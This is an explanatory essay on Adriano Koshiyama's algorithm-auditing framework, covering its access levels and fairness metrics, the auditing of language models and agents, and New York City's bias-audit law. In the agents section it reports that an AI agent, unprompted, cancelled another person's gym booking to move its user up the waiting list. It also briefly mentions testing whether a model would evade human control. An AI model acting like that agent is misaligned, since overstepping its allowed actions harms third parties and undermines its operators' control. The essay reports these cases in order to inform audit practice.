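# Adriano Koshiyama on algorithm auditing and commercial AI assurance

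## Who Koshiyama is and why he argues for auditing algorithms

Adriano Koshiyama is a computer scientist who co-founded Holistic AI, a company that sells software and services for auditing AI systems. His best-known research is a framework for algorithm audits, which use stated criteria to assess whether an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe. He did almost all of this work with co-authors. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim et al., 2024), a journal article with 22 authors, sets out the framework most fully. Its second author, the philosopher Emre Kazim, is also Koshiyama's business partner.

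Koshiyama trained in economics and engineering in Brazil before taking a doctorate in computer science at University College London (UCL). According to *Adriano Koshiyama*, Holistic AI's biography of him, he also did research and development in the AI labs of the bank Goldman Sachs and spent part of his doctorate at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. The 2024 article's reference list gives some idea of the route he took. It includes a 2018 paper of his on detecting abrupt shifts in the data that a model receives, a 2020 paper on algorithms in capital markets, and a 2019 talk he prepared at UCL with Zeynep Engin on "fairness, robustness and explainability" in automated decisions. The audit framework would later test those three properties, along with privacy.

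Kazim came to the subject from philosophy. He was a postdoc who had written about digital ethics, by his own account more or less by accident, when he joined UCL's computer science department in 2018 and met Koshiyama there. In *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, an interview with Behrens, he recalled engineers in the department asking how they could show the public that an algorithm deserved trust. At the time, the Cambridge Analytica affair and American courts' use of algorithms to predict reoffending were in the news. People wanted algorithms assessed, Kazim said, but nobody had an evidence base for how to do it. So Koshiyama and his co-authors wrote a framework, which the group piloted before the company was founded.

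The dates fit this story only loosely. Holistic AI gives its founding year as 2020, and the first public version of the framework dates from January 2021, so the pilots must have used a draft or continued into the company's first months. Either way, the research and the business developed together, which matters when judging the research's prediction of a market for audits.

Koshiyama and Kazim, whom Behrens introduced as chief operating officer, are now co-chief executives, according to Holistic AI's *Emre Kazim*, a company biography current in 2026. In the latest leadership change, Holistic AI (2026) announced in June that Vahé Torossian, a former Microsoft executive, had joined its board. Koshiyama also remains an honorary research fellow at UCL and sits on an advisory group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

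### From AI ethics to audits

The case for audits starts from a view of what AI ethics had and had not achieved by about 2020. In *A high-level overview of AI ethics*, published in *Patterns*, Kazim and Koshiyama (2021) describe the field as a response to growing concern about AI's impact. They place it within digital ethics, which covers new digital technologies generally.

*AI Ethics 101*, a short Holistic AI guide that points readers to the paper, sorts the field's concerns into six themes. Human agency, or wellbeing, covers AI's effects on society and on people's control over their lives. Safety covers reliability, malicious use and fallback plans. Privacy covers how much data a system collects and who looks after it. Transparency means that affected people can learn what a system is for and why it decided as it did. Fairness includes testing for bias, making the technology accessible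 and asking the wider public for its views. Accountability requires human oversight and assessments of likely harm.

Four of these themes appear in the audit framework as properties to test, under the names robustness, privacy, explainability and fairness. The other two are hard to quantify, and the 2024 article covers them under governance, as questions of who makes decisions and who is liable when something goes wrong.

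The same guide describes three approaches to making AI more ethical. The first relies on principles, or guidelines for how people should build and use AI. Medical ethics is the model, because it already has well-established rules and ways of holding practitioners to them. The second relies on processes. A team that practises "ethical by design" consults experts and settles which laws and standards apply while it is still designing the system, so that it can judge the design against them. The third, ethical consciousness, relies on people acting well because they are morally aware and want to do the right thing. A company tries to encourage this through its codes of conduct and culture.

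By 2024, Koshiyama and colleagues were presenting the list as a history. Citing an earlier version of the overview, they write that AI ethics has passed through three broad phases: principles, then ethical by design, and now a phase concerned with the need to "standardize and operationalize" the discipline. They propose auditing as the instrument for this phase. Ethical consciousness is no longer on the list, and they do not comment on the change. A plausible reason is that regulators and customers cannot inspect a company's motives, but they can check a test result against a published standard.

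Turning principles into engineering is also difficult, or "non-trivial" in the paper's words. A developer who accepts that a system should be fair still does not know which data to collect or which figure to compute, and an audit forces somebody to decide.

Kazim gave Behrens a further reason of his own. He said the word "ethics" is too contentious, since everyone has an ethical outlook and will argue for it. He was also wary of leaving judgments about algorithms to small boards of ethicists. Industry already understood the terms "auditing" and "risk management", which suggested something systematic that could work at scale.

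This seems to explain why companies find audits easier to accept, but it is less clear that the change of vocabulary removes the dispute. Koshiyama and colleagues themselves point out that ideas of fairness rest on differing philosophical traditions, and that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Somebody therefore has to choose the definition before the audit can begin, and that choice is as much an ethical one as anything an ethics board would have discussed. The audit makes the choice explicit, so that others can object to it.

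### Algorithm conduct and the comparison with financial audit

The 2024 article explains why algorithm auditing became pressing when it did by applying the five Vs of "big data" to "Big Algo". On this account, billions of algorithms (volume) will soon make decisions in real time with little human intervention (velocity), in fields from medicine to finance (variety). It then becomes critical whether they are accurate, fair and lawful (veracity), and there is money to be made from new services (value). The numbers are rhetorical, but the underlying point is that people cannot review decisions one at a time when machines make them this quickly, so they have to review the machines instead.

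Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim (2021) write in *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, a post for the OECD's AI policy site, that people's worries have shifted from data protection in the 2010s to "algorithm conduct" now. Data protection concerns what information an organisation holds about people, who may see it and whether there was a good reason to collect it, while conduct is what the algorithm does with that information.

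An example from the 2024 article illustrates the difference, although the article uses it to make a point about explainability. Koshiyama and his co-authors examined a mortgage application algorithm that did not take the applicant's sex as an input. When they broke the results down by declared sex, they found that income and loan size affected the algorithm's judgments about women significantly more than its judgments about men. Someone who reviewed only the list of inputs might well have approved the algorithm, because the disparity shows up only in its behaviour.

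Koshiyama and his co-authors draw their main analogy with financial audits. They write that governments, business and society will eventually require algorithm audits too, which they define as "formal assurance that algorithms are legal, ethical and safe". They leave most of the comparison unexplained. In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks a company's books against accounting standards and signs an opinion, which investors can rely on without seeing the books. A loan applicant or a regulator is in much the same position with a bank's credit model. They have an interest in how it works but usually can't find out, and the bank may have good commercial reasons for not showing it to them. An auditor whom both sides trust would solve this problem.

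The analogy is strongest on the need for a trusted go-between and weaker on standards. Accountants work from rules long settled by their profession and the law, while the 2024 article describes AI standards that various bodies were still writing, including the European organisations charged with drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. Kazim similarly conceded to Behrens that a competitive market of outside auditors would probably need a generally accepted best practice first.

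He also thought the analogy with financial auditing was limited because financial audits usually just record the current state of things. His company, he said, also looks for risks, tests them, proposes remedies and, once the client has applied them, declares the system assured. He compared this to a medical diagnosis and thought "assurance" was a more accurate word for it. But an algorithm auditor who recommends remedies and then certifies the outcome is judging the results of their own advice. An accountant who told a client how to correct its books and then signed them off would likewise lose some of the independence that makes a financial audit worth having.

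The analogy has held up in part as a forecast. In 2021 Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim called compulsory audits "one option". Three years later, in another OECD post, *Towards algorithm auditing: A research overview*, Koshiyama, Chatterjee, Kazim and colleagues (2024) wrote that algorithm audits "are becoming the norm in AI". They name two laws that require them, New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act on online platforms. Neither was in force when the first version of the framework appeared, so Koshiyama and his colleagues did anticipate some legal requirements, but two laws of limited scope don't yet make audits the norm.

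### One paper in three versions

The framework has appeared three times. *Towards Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2021) was a 31-page preprint with 20 authors. *Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022) was an 11-page version for *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering association IEEE. The full-length article came out in *Royal Society Open Science* in May 2024, with all 20 original authors and two more, Airlie Hilliard and Siddhant Chatterjee. Its affiliations are unusually mixed for a computer science paper and include UCL and other universities, companies such as Cisco and Unilever, the British tax authority, a government centre for data ethics, and Holistic AI itself.

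The versions of *Towards Algorithm Auditing* open with different disasters. The 2021 abstract begins with Volkswagen's "Dieselgate", in which software in the company's cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The fines came to $34.69 billion, according to the abstract. It then cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $450 million through a fault in its automated trading system. Investors rescued the firm and a rival later took it over, although the abstract describes Knight as having gone bankrupt. The third example is a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after it showed bias against women.

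The 2024 abstract keeps only Amazon's tool from the earlier cases. It adds Google's photo software, which labelled a black couple as gorillas in 2015, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. The abstract still refers to "major financial or reputational damage", but it omits the two earlier cases that had a financial cost attached, and all three cases it includes involve prejudice.

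This changes the emphasis more than the argument. The framework covers hand-written rules and trading programs as well as machine learning, and the older cases illustrated that range better. Dieselgate also differed from the other cases because the software did exactly what its makers intended, and an auditor who relied on their documents might never have caught the problem. The OECD post of July 2024 still mentions emissions scandals and companies "going bust due to their algorithms".

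The definition of auditing changed too. A Holistic AI glossary entry, which credits the preprint, defines it as "assessing, mitigating, and assuring an algorithm's safety, legality, and ethics". The 2024 article replaces "mitigating" with "monitoring". This makes more sense, because mitigating an algorithm's safety would, read literally, mean reducing it. The new word also makes auditing a continuing activity, and the July 2024 post explicitly says that organisations should repeat audits periodically, particularly after a system is updated. The 2024 article still includes mitigation as one of the four activities of auditing, along with development, assessment and assurance, and its longer definition refers to "socio-technical interventions".

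All three versions are conceptual work. The preprint's subtitle called it a survey. The article's subtitle drops the word, but its stated goal is still to survey the key areas and start a debate, and it describes its contribution as a list of definitions and a taxonomy. It organises existing findings on bias, robustness, explainability and privacy, fields that had developed largely separately, and adds a scale of how much of a system an auditor may see. It contains charts and small examples like the mortgage one, but no new dataset and no results from the pilots that Kazim mentioned. It therefore doesn't show how often such audits catch a harmful system, or whether audited systems do less harm afterwards. Its forecast that auditing is "poised for exponential growth" is the opinion of well-placed people, some of whom had already founded a company based on that expectation.

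Koshiyama and colleagues are not quite consistent about where an audit stops. They list mitigation as part of auditing but later discuss it under the heading "After audit", and they sometimes use "audit" and "assurance" interchangeably. It helps to keep the three terms separate. Suppose a lender wants to know whether its credit model treats men and women alike. The audit is the assessment, in which someone compares the model's decisions for the two groups against a stated criterion and finds, say, a gap. Mitigation is a change to data, model or procedure that reduces a risk the audit found. Here, the lender's developers might retrain the model on more representative records, and the auditor would then test it again. Assurance is a declaration, backed by evidence, that a system conforms to set standards, practices or rules. It covers only the rules the auditor used, and Koshiyama and colleagues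 warn that a system with such a declaration can still break a law the auditor did not consider.

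## How to carry out an audit by the framework

Koshiyama and his co-authors wrote the 2024 article as a taxonomy, so an auditor has to put its parts in order. The auditor describes the system, chooses which risks to examine, determines the level of access, runs tests, weighs the results against each other, recommends changes and tests again.

### Describing the system and choosing the risks

An audit starts with a description of the data, the model and its development. For Koshiyama and colleagues, data means the inputs and outputs, along with any simulated environment. The model includes its parameters and the objective it is trained towards. Development covers design, documentation and infrastructure, including open-source libraries. They also suggest that designers state in advance what the algorithm is supposed to do, so that others can judge whether it does it. For example, one hiring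 tool might predict who will do the job well, and another whom the managers would have picked. Even if their code were identical, an auditor would need different outcome data to check each one.

The auditor then chooses which of the framework's four risk verticals to test. Robustness means that the system works safely and resists tampering, and fairness means that it doesn't treat people or organisations unfairly. Explainability means that users and developers can understand the system's decisions, and privacy means that it doesn't leak personal or critical data. Each vertical applies at every stage of development. For fairness, an auditor would check early on whether the data represent the population in a balanced way, and later whether anyone monitors the running system for bias.

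Fairness is an obvious priority when a system makes decisions about people, as is robustness when an inaccurate or brittle system could lose a company money or damage its reputation. The article leaves a method for ranking the risks to future work, so the auditor and client have to decide the order themselves. In their OECD summary, Koshiyama and colleagues add a fifth vertical, efficacy, for the risk that a system underperforms at its intended task. The journal article treats accuracy as part of robustness.

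### Seven levels of access

The level of access is how much of a system the auditor may see or run. Koshiyama and his co-authors divide access into seven levels, and each higher level allows further tests. Researchers usually distinguish only "black-box" access, where the auditor can query a system but not look inside it, from "white-box" access, where nothing is hidden.

| Level | What the auditor holds | Main tests it adds |
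|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and developers' answers, but no use of the algorithm | Checklists |
| 2. Model | The ability to submit artificial inputs and see the results | Adversarial attacks; which variables affect the result |
| 3. Input | The real input data from training and validation | Selection rates by group; membership inference |
| 4. Outcome | The true outcomes for those data | Accuracy; error rates by group |
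| 5. Parameter | Control of the model's parameters | Stability of predictions, explanations and bias measures |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective used in training | Stress tests; trade-off between bias and loss |
| 7. White box | Everything the developer sees, including the type of model | Review of how the developer chose and built the model |

The article matches each level to a typical application: sales forecasting to Level 1, recruitment to Level 3, credit scoring to Level 4 and self-driving vehicles to Level 7. According to the article, an auditor's findings should become more detailed and accurate as the level rises, while the company conceals less.

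### The tests

For robustness, the basic measure is expected loss, the average penalty for the system's mistakes:

Expected loss = E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

Here x is the input, f(x) the system's prediction, y the true outcome and L the penalty for the difference between the prediction and the outcome. E is the average over all the cases the system could be given. The auditor doesn't have all of those cases, so they average over a validation set. If L is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, an average loss of 0.3 means the system is right seven times in ten.

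Adversarial risk applies the same penalty to the worst case:

Adversarial risk = E[ max L(y, f(x + δ)) ]

The auditor finds the small change δ, within set limits, that most worsens each prediction, and then averages the resulting losses. A credit model could have a low expected loss but a high adversarial risk if trivial changes to an application reversed its decisions. Both formulas require the true outcomes, so they belong at Level 4. An auditor at Level 2, who can only submit artificial inputs, can show that a decision changes but can't always tell which decision was right.

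Permutation importance is a good main test for explainability. The auditor shuffles one variable, such as income, among the records and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall means the model relies heavily on that variable. Koshiyama and his co-authors also ran the test on their mortgage algorithm with a bias measure in place of accuracy, and found that applicant income, loan purpose and loan type contributed to the disparity between men and women.

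To test privacy, an auditor can try membership inference, which means using a model's responses to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If the attempt succeeds more often than guessing would, the model leaks information. If the model was trained on a clinic's patient records, merely learning that someone's record was included could reveal an illness.

Fairness has several competing measures. The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates whom a tool selects, and the impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group it is compared with. The statistical parity difference subtracts the rates instead:

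Statistical parity difference = P(ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(ŷ = 1 | group B)

In this formula, ŷ = 1 means that the tool selects the candidate. The average odds difference compares how the tool treats qualified and unqualified people in each group:

Average odds difference = ½ × ((FPR of A − FPR of B) + (TPR of A − TPR of B))

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified candidates the tool selects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified candidates it selects.

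Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the tool selects 70% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in each group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified | 100 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 70 | 21 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |

The impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70, and the parity difference is 0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12. By both measures, the tool appears to disadvantage women. But the average odds difference is 0, because the tool treats equally qualified men and women alike. The whole gap comes from the larger share of qualified men among the applicants.

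An auditor at Level 3 can calculate the first two measures but not the third, which needs the true outcomes available at Level 4. (Koshiyama and his co-authors nevertheless class New York City's bias audit, which relies on impact ratios, as a Level 4 audit.) Even then, somebody has to decide who counts as qualified. If managers who underrated women make that judgment, the average odds difference will reflect their prejudice and still come out at 0. The measure can also hide real gaps, since a false positive rate 10 points higher for one group would cancel out a true positive rate 10 points lower. Reporting the two gaps separately is safer.

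### Trade-offs and mitigation

Improving one result often worsens another, and Koshiyama and his co-authors write that there is hardly ever a solution, "only trade-offs to be managed". In one chart they plot many configurations of an algorithm by accuracy and parity difference. They set bias limits of −0.1 and 0.1 and a minimum accuracy of 0.53, which leaves three acceptable configurations. The hiring tool above would fail the bias limit, although it treats equally qualified men and women alike. An accuracy of 0.53 is barely better than guessing on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The chart therefore shows how to apply limits that someone has already chosen. For help choosing them, the article refers designers to the business, its end users, and the field's standards and regulations.

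In a second example, the developer drops every variable with an importance below 0.025, which cuts the number from 20 to 8. The company then needs less information about each person, and its model is easier to explain. However, the model may also be easier to reverse-engineer, which is a privacy risk. Fairness and privacy can conflict more directly, because an auditor cannot compare men with women unless someone has recorded each person's gender.

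Developers can mitigate bias before training by giving some records more weight or adding examples from a minority group. They can also build a fairness constraint into the training or adjust the model's decisions afterwards. Other verticals have other remedies, such as training on adversarial examples for robustness or adding calibrated noise for privacy.

In the hiring example, raising the women's selection rate to 40% would mean selecting 12 more women. The tool rejected only nine qualified women, so at least three of the 12 would be unqualified. The change would bring the parity difference to zero but move the average odds difference away from zero. The auditor therefore has to repeat the tests after a mitigation, including those the system had already passed. For a Level 7 audit, the article proposes interviews with the development and business teams, a close examination of the system,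 a written report, redevelopment and then another audit. At Level 1, the developers assess themselves, receive recommendations and document the result.

### What limited access does to an audit

Of the seven levels, Koshiyama and his co-authors consider Level 7 more suitable for internal auditors or in-house consultants, because outsiders would need agreements about confidentiality, data and intellectual property. They also recommend white-box audits for the riskier systems. This is awkward, because a self-driving vehicle would then get its deepest examination from people who work for its maker. Level 6 partly solves this problem, since they consider it open to outsiders too.

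Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, are less willing to accept the compromise. They point out that finance has standardised its audits despite similar worries about disclosure, and that privileged, secure access can contain the risks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) goes further for AI agents and proposes an "independence-graded" audit protocol, whereas the seven levels grade only access.

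Zaccour and her co-authors also tested what happens when outsiders receive poor data. They trained models on two public datasets, covering about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia and about 222,000 low-income New Yorkers, and then simulated audits for racial bias. In one case, where the true parity difference was −0.07, the simulated audits found bias against the wrong group in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500. If the 300 applicants in the hiring example were a sample from a larger pool, a rough 95% interval for the difference of −0.12 would run from −0.23 to −0.01.

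Estimates for the New York model also became unreliable after the simulated company removed only two or three of the least important variables from the audit data. A company that removes variables from its data for privacy therefore has to remove them from the model too, or the auditor will be testing the model on incomplete records.

Simple tables did much better. They showed only how many right and wrong predictions of each kind there were for each group, with random noise added to protect individuals. The resulting estimates were accurate unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used tables of this kind to investigate an algorithm used to detect childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

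This complicates the claim that findings improve with each level. An auditor with such a table can calculate all three fairness measures in the hiring example without querying the model or seeing individual records, while an auditor with Level 4 access to 500 records may get the direction of the bias wrong. The levels describe what kinds of information an auditor has, so an audit plan also needs to specify how much information the auditor will have and how complete it will be.

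The step from Level 2 to Level 3 seems to matter as much as the framework implies. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000. The true parity gap between the sexes was 0.01. They then simulated an auditor who could query the model but, lacking Californian data, used another state's population. The estimates were off by about 0.13 on average, and data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, would have led the auditor to the wrong conclusion.

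To remedy this, they propose that the company release noisy or synthetic records that preserve the relationships between group, prediction and true outcome. Zaccour and her co-authors found that synthetic data consistently hid disparities, but they used general-purpose generators that were not specifically designed to preserve those relationships. The two results are compatible, but an auditor would have to know which method the company had used and trust that the company had applied it honestly. That trust is a weak point in any audit by query. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company that knows what reference data an auditor will compare its answers with can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

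### Language models

The framework's notation describes a system that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x), which the auditor can compare with a true outcome y. This suits a credit model but fits a language model less well, because a language model writes open-ended text, often with no single correct answer. The same language model may also screen job applicants for one company and answer customers' questions for another.

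Koshiyama worked on this problem in hiring as one of nine co-authors on *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 300 real résumés, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and removed names and other signs of gender. They made three versions of each, one with "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. Ten language models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked each résumé's three versions by score.

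This design doesn't need a true outcome. The male and female versions describe the same person, so a difference in qualifications can't explain a gap between them, whereas it did in the hiring example. Wang and colleagues found significant bias against men in seven of the ten models in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. For eight of the ten, the result held when they varied how much of the résumé the model saw.

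They also calculated an impact ratio, but relied mainly on permutation tests, which shuffle the male and female labels 100,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The ratio can miss a consistent bias because a tie counts as a success for both versions. If a model gave both versions the same score in 90 cases out of 100 and preferred the woman in the other ten, the men's ratio would be 0.90, which looks reassuring even though every difference went against the men.

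The direction of the bias isn't the same in all hiring tasks. For *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi used 332,044 Indian job advertisements to test several mid-sized open-source models. According to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools 'Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles'* (2025), when these models had to choose between equally qualified men and women, they tended to recommend men, especially for better-paid jobs. The two studies differ in models, task and data, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that an auditor should test a model in the job it will do, with the instructions it will receive. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies.

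System prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds out of the user's sight, make an audit harder. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. All six described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. The model's developer and the company deploying it may each add instructions that the other cannot see. A deployer could therefore show an auditor everything it has and still not provide the framework's Level 7 (white-box) access, which assumes that one developer sees the whole system.

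When a system's output is prose, the auditor often needs another model to judge it. One such model is HEARTS, a detector of stereotypes in text that Koshiyama co-authored and that *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) lists among earlier work. These tools also need testing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who used AI agents to help probe a system wanted to know how reliably the failure-detecting agent worked and whether the agent that wrote test scenarios had information about current attacks. The study recommends evaluating the auditing agents periodically and recording which versions an audit used.

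### Agents and safety

Agents, which use a language model to take actions through other software, are harder to fit into the framework. *Agents of Chaos* argues that even a model that is strong at isolated tasks can fail in new ways once it has tools and a memory. In its August brief, Holistic AI (2026) describes an Australian man who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations. Without being told to remove anyone, it tried this on the person at the top of the list and moved the man up.

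Level 7 access to the model alone wouldn't have revealed the flaw in the gym's booking system. An auditor would have needed to test the two together, or at least to see a record of what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the life cycle of a model, from training to monitoring, and what an agent does while running, such as calling tools, delegating work, retrying and asking for approval. The five stages of development in Koshiyama's framework follow the model's life cycle. The last stage includes monitoring, where an auditor could add records of an agent's actions, but the article doesn't say what those records should contain.

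The framework treats safety mainly as robustness, and *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI* calls the vertical "Safety/Robustness". Under this heading, the 2024 article covers whether a system resists attack, has a fallback plan, makes accurate judgments and behaves reliably. Safeguards should be stronger where the potential harm is greater.

For risks that nobody has anticipated, Koshiyama and his co-authors recommend red teaming, in which testers play a hostile agent and look for weaknesses in the system and the organisation around it. They accept that some unknown risks will remain, and hope companies will publish their methods of attack and mitigation so that others can learn. Red teaming might have exposed the gym's faulty booking system, although the agent there was only carrying out an ordinary request.

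The article does not discuss catastrophic risk, meaning harm to a whole society or to humanity. The most serious harms it mentions are injury and death, and its tests cover failures of particular systems. An auditor worried about larger dangers would have to add tests, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would evade human control.

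## Auditing a hiring tool and meeting New York City's bias-audit law

Koshiyama and his colleagues applied the framework to recruitment within a year of the first preprint. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) discusses tools that screen résumés, interview candidates by chatbot, or use games and video to estimate personality and intelligence.

They list four risks for a company that builds or buys such a tool. Compliance risk is that the company may break employment, discrimination or data protection law, and reputational risk is that the public may see its hiring as unethical. Financial risk covers fines, lawsuits, lost customers and the cost of hiring the wrong people. Governance risk is that the company loses control of the tool because nobody monitors or reports on it. All four are risks to the company, so an unfair rejection counts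 only if it leads to a lawsuit or scandal, or if the company misses out on a good employee. A company therefore has a reason to audit its tool, but also a reason not to disclose a bad result.

An auditor can examine the tool's data, model and development process. They check the data for protected characteristics such as sex, and for proxies that reveal them. Amazon's abandoned tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", so deleting the applicant's sex would not have been enough. The auditor checks the model for overfitting, which means it has learned the quirks of its training data and will do badly with other applicants. To review the development process, the auditor asks why the team chose each variable and whether it tested for differences between groups.

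How deep the audit should go depends on the context. Kazim and colleagues rate a tool as riskier the more it runs by itself, and less risky if a person can intervene in every decision. They consider a simple filter at the start of hiring low-risk, whereas a tool that chooses who gets a final interview needs closer inspection. The kind of data also matters, since reading emotions from a candidate's face is more contentious than analyzing a written answer.

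The advice about early filters is questionable. These filters usually reject the most people, and human oversight at the end of the process does little for them because the manager sees only the candidates who got through.

Kazim and colleagues recommend a high level of access for recruitment audits but don't give it a number. The 2024 article lists recruitment as typical of Level 3, which doesn't give the auditor the true outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with the recruitment paper. One of the paper's bias measures, the average odds difference, requires Level 4, and its checks on the model require even more access. The 2024 table may describe the access companies usually give. If so, an auditor who wants to follow the recruitment paper has to ask for more.

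### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023. Employers may not use an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. As quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

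The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this definition. The tool's output has to be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a written test 30% each, but not if the employer uses the same tool and swaps the weights of the score and the interview.

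In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the department's file of responses to its second draft, the employment law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp warned that employers would describe every decision as holistic, with no factor weighted above the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to narrow the definition further, to cover only tools whose output was the sole factor in a decision. The department adopted neither proposal.

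The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. To get each group's impact ratio, the auditor divides its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The law does not require tests for age or disability.

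The audit normally uses historical data from real use of the tool. Several employers can share one audit, as long as each contributes its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and explain where they came from.

The employer must publish a summary on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also say how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer it. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day,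 and the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although American employers often use the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. In the department's example of a "culture fit" score, white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women have one of 0.33. An employer with those results, or with the 0.70 ratio in the earlier example, could publish them and keep using the tool, but it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

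The four-fifths rule would be an imperfect pass mark anyway. In a comment on the first draft, published on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) page, Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out that selection rates of 1.5% and 2% (half a percentage point apart) break the rule, while rates of 76% and 95% (19 points apart) satisfy it.

Ratios for small groups are also hard to interpret. In the department's example of a résumé screener, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The final rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, as long as the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. This avoids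 drawing strong conclusions from a few decisions, but the smallest minorities may get no ratio.

### Tools that give scores

Many tools score each candidate and leave the employer to decide how many to take. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for all candidates. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

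Suppose two groups have 100 candidates each. In group A, 50 people score 90 and 50 score 40. In group B, 50 score 60 and 50 score 10. The median of all 200 scores is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But an employer who selects the 50 highest-scoring candidates selects only members of group A.

| Employer accepts | From A | From B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
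| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Scores of 40 or more | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Scores of 60 or more | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Scores of 90 or more | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The median rule tests only the cut-off in the third row, where half the candidates pass. An employer with 200 applicants and a few vacancies would probably use a stricter cut-off.

The department's first draft compared average scores instead. The averages here are 65 and 35, a ratio of 0.54, so the discarded rule would have revealed the problem. But *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a paper Koshiyama co-wrote at Holistic AI, showed that this rule fails in other cases. If two groups have the same average and median but one group's scores are more spread out, both rules give a ratio of 1.0, even though a high cut-off would favour the group with the wider spread and a low cut-off would favour the other.

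Filippi and her co-authors' remedy is to consider every cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a proportion p of all candidates. If every value of p is equally likely, their two measures are:

AucDI = ∫ R(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

PfDI = the share of values of p for which R(p) ≥ 0.8

AucDI is the average ratio, and PfDI is the probability that a randomly chosen cut-off satisfies the four-fifths rule. Each row of the example table covers a quarter of the range of p, so group B has an AucDI of (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625 and a PfDI of 0.5. Both are below 0.8, the paper's tentative limit.

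The researchers then tested the measures on data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50. They had the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates, which gave them 20 comparisons. In 16, the median rule and the real cut-off gave the same result on which groups had ratios below 0.8. In three of the other four, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not under the median rule. One of these ratios fell only from 0.80 at the median to 0.79 at the cut-off, while the other two, both for candidates of two or more ethnicities, fell from 0.85 to 0.75 and from 0.88 to 0.78.

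The proposed measures had mixed results on the same data. AucDI missed both of the clearer cases. PfDI caught all three, but it gave Asian candidates a score of only 0.5 under a model where their ratio at the real cut-off was 0.91. Filippi and colleagues don't claim that their measures always detect bias, and they say that an auditor who knows the cut-off should treat the scores as yes-or-no decisions. This seems better than relying on either measure. An auditor could ask how many candidates the employer usually takes and calculate the ratio at that cut-off.

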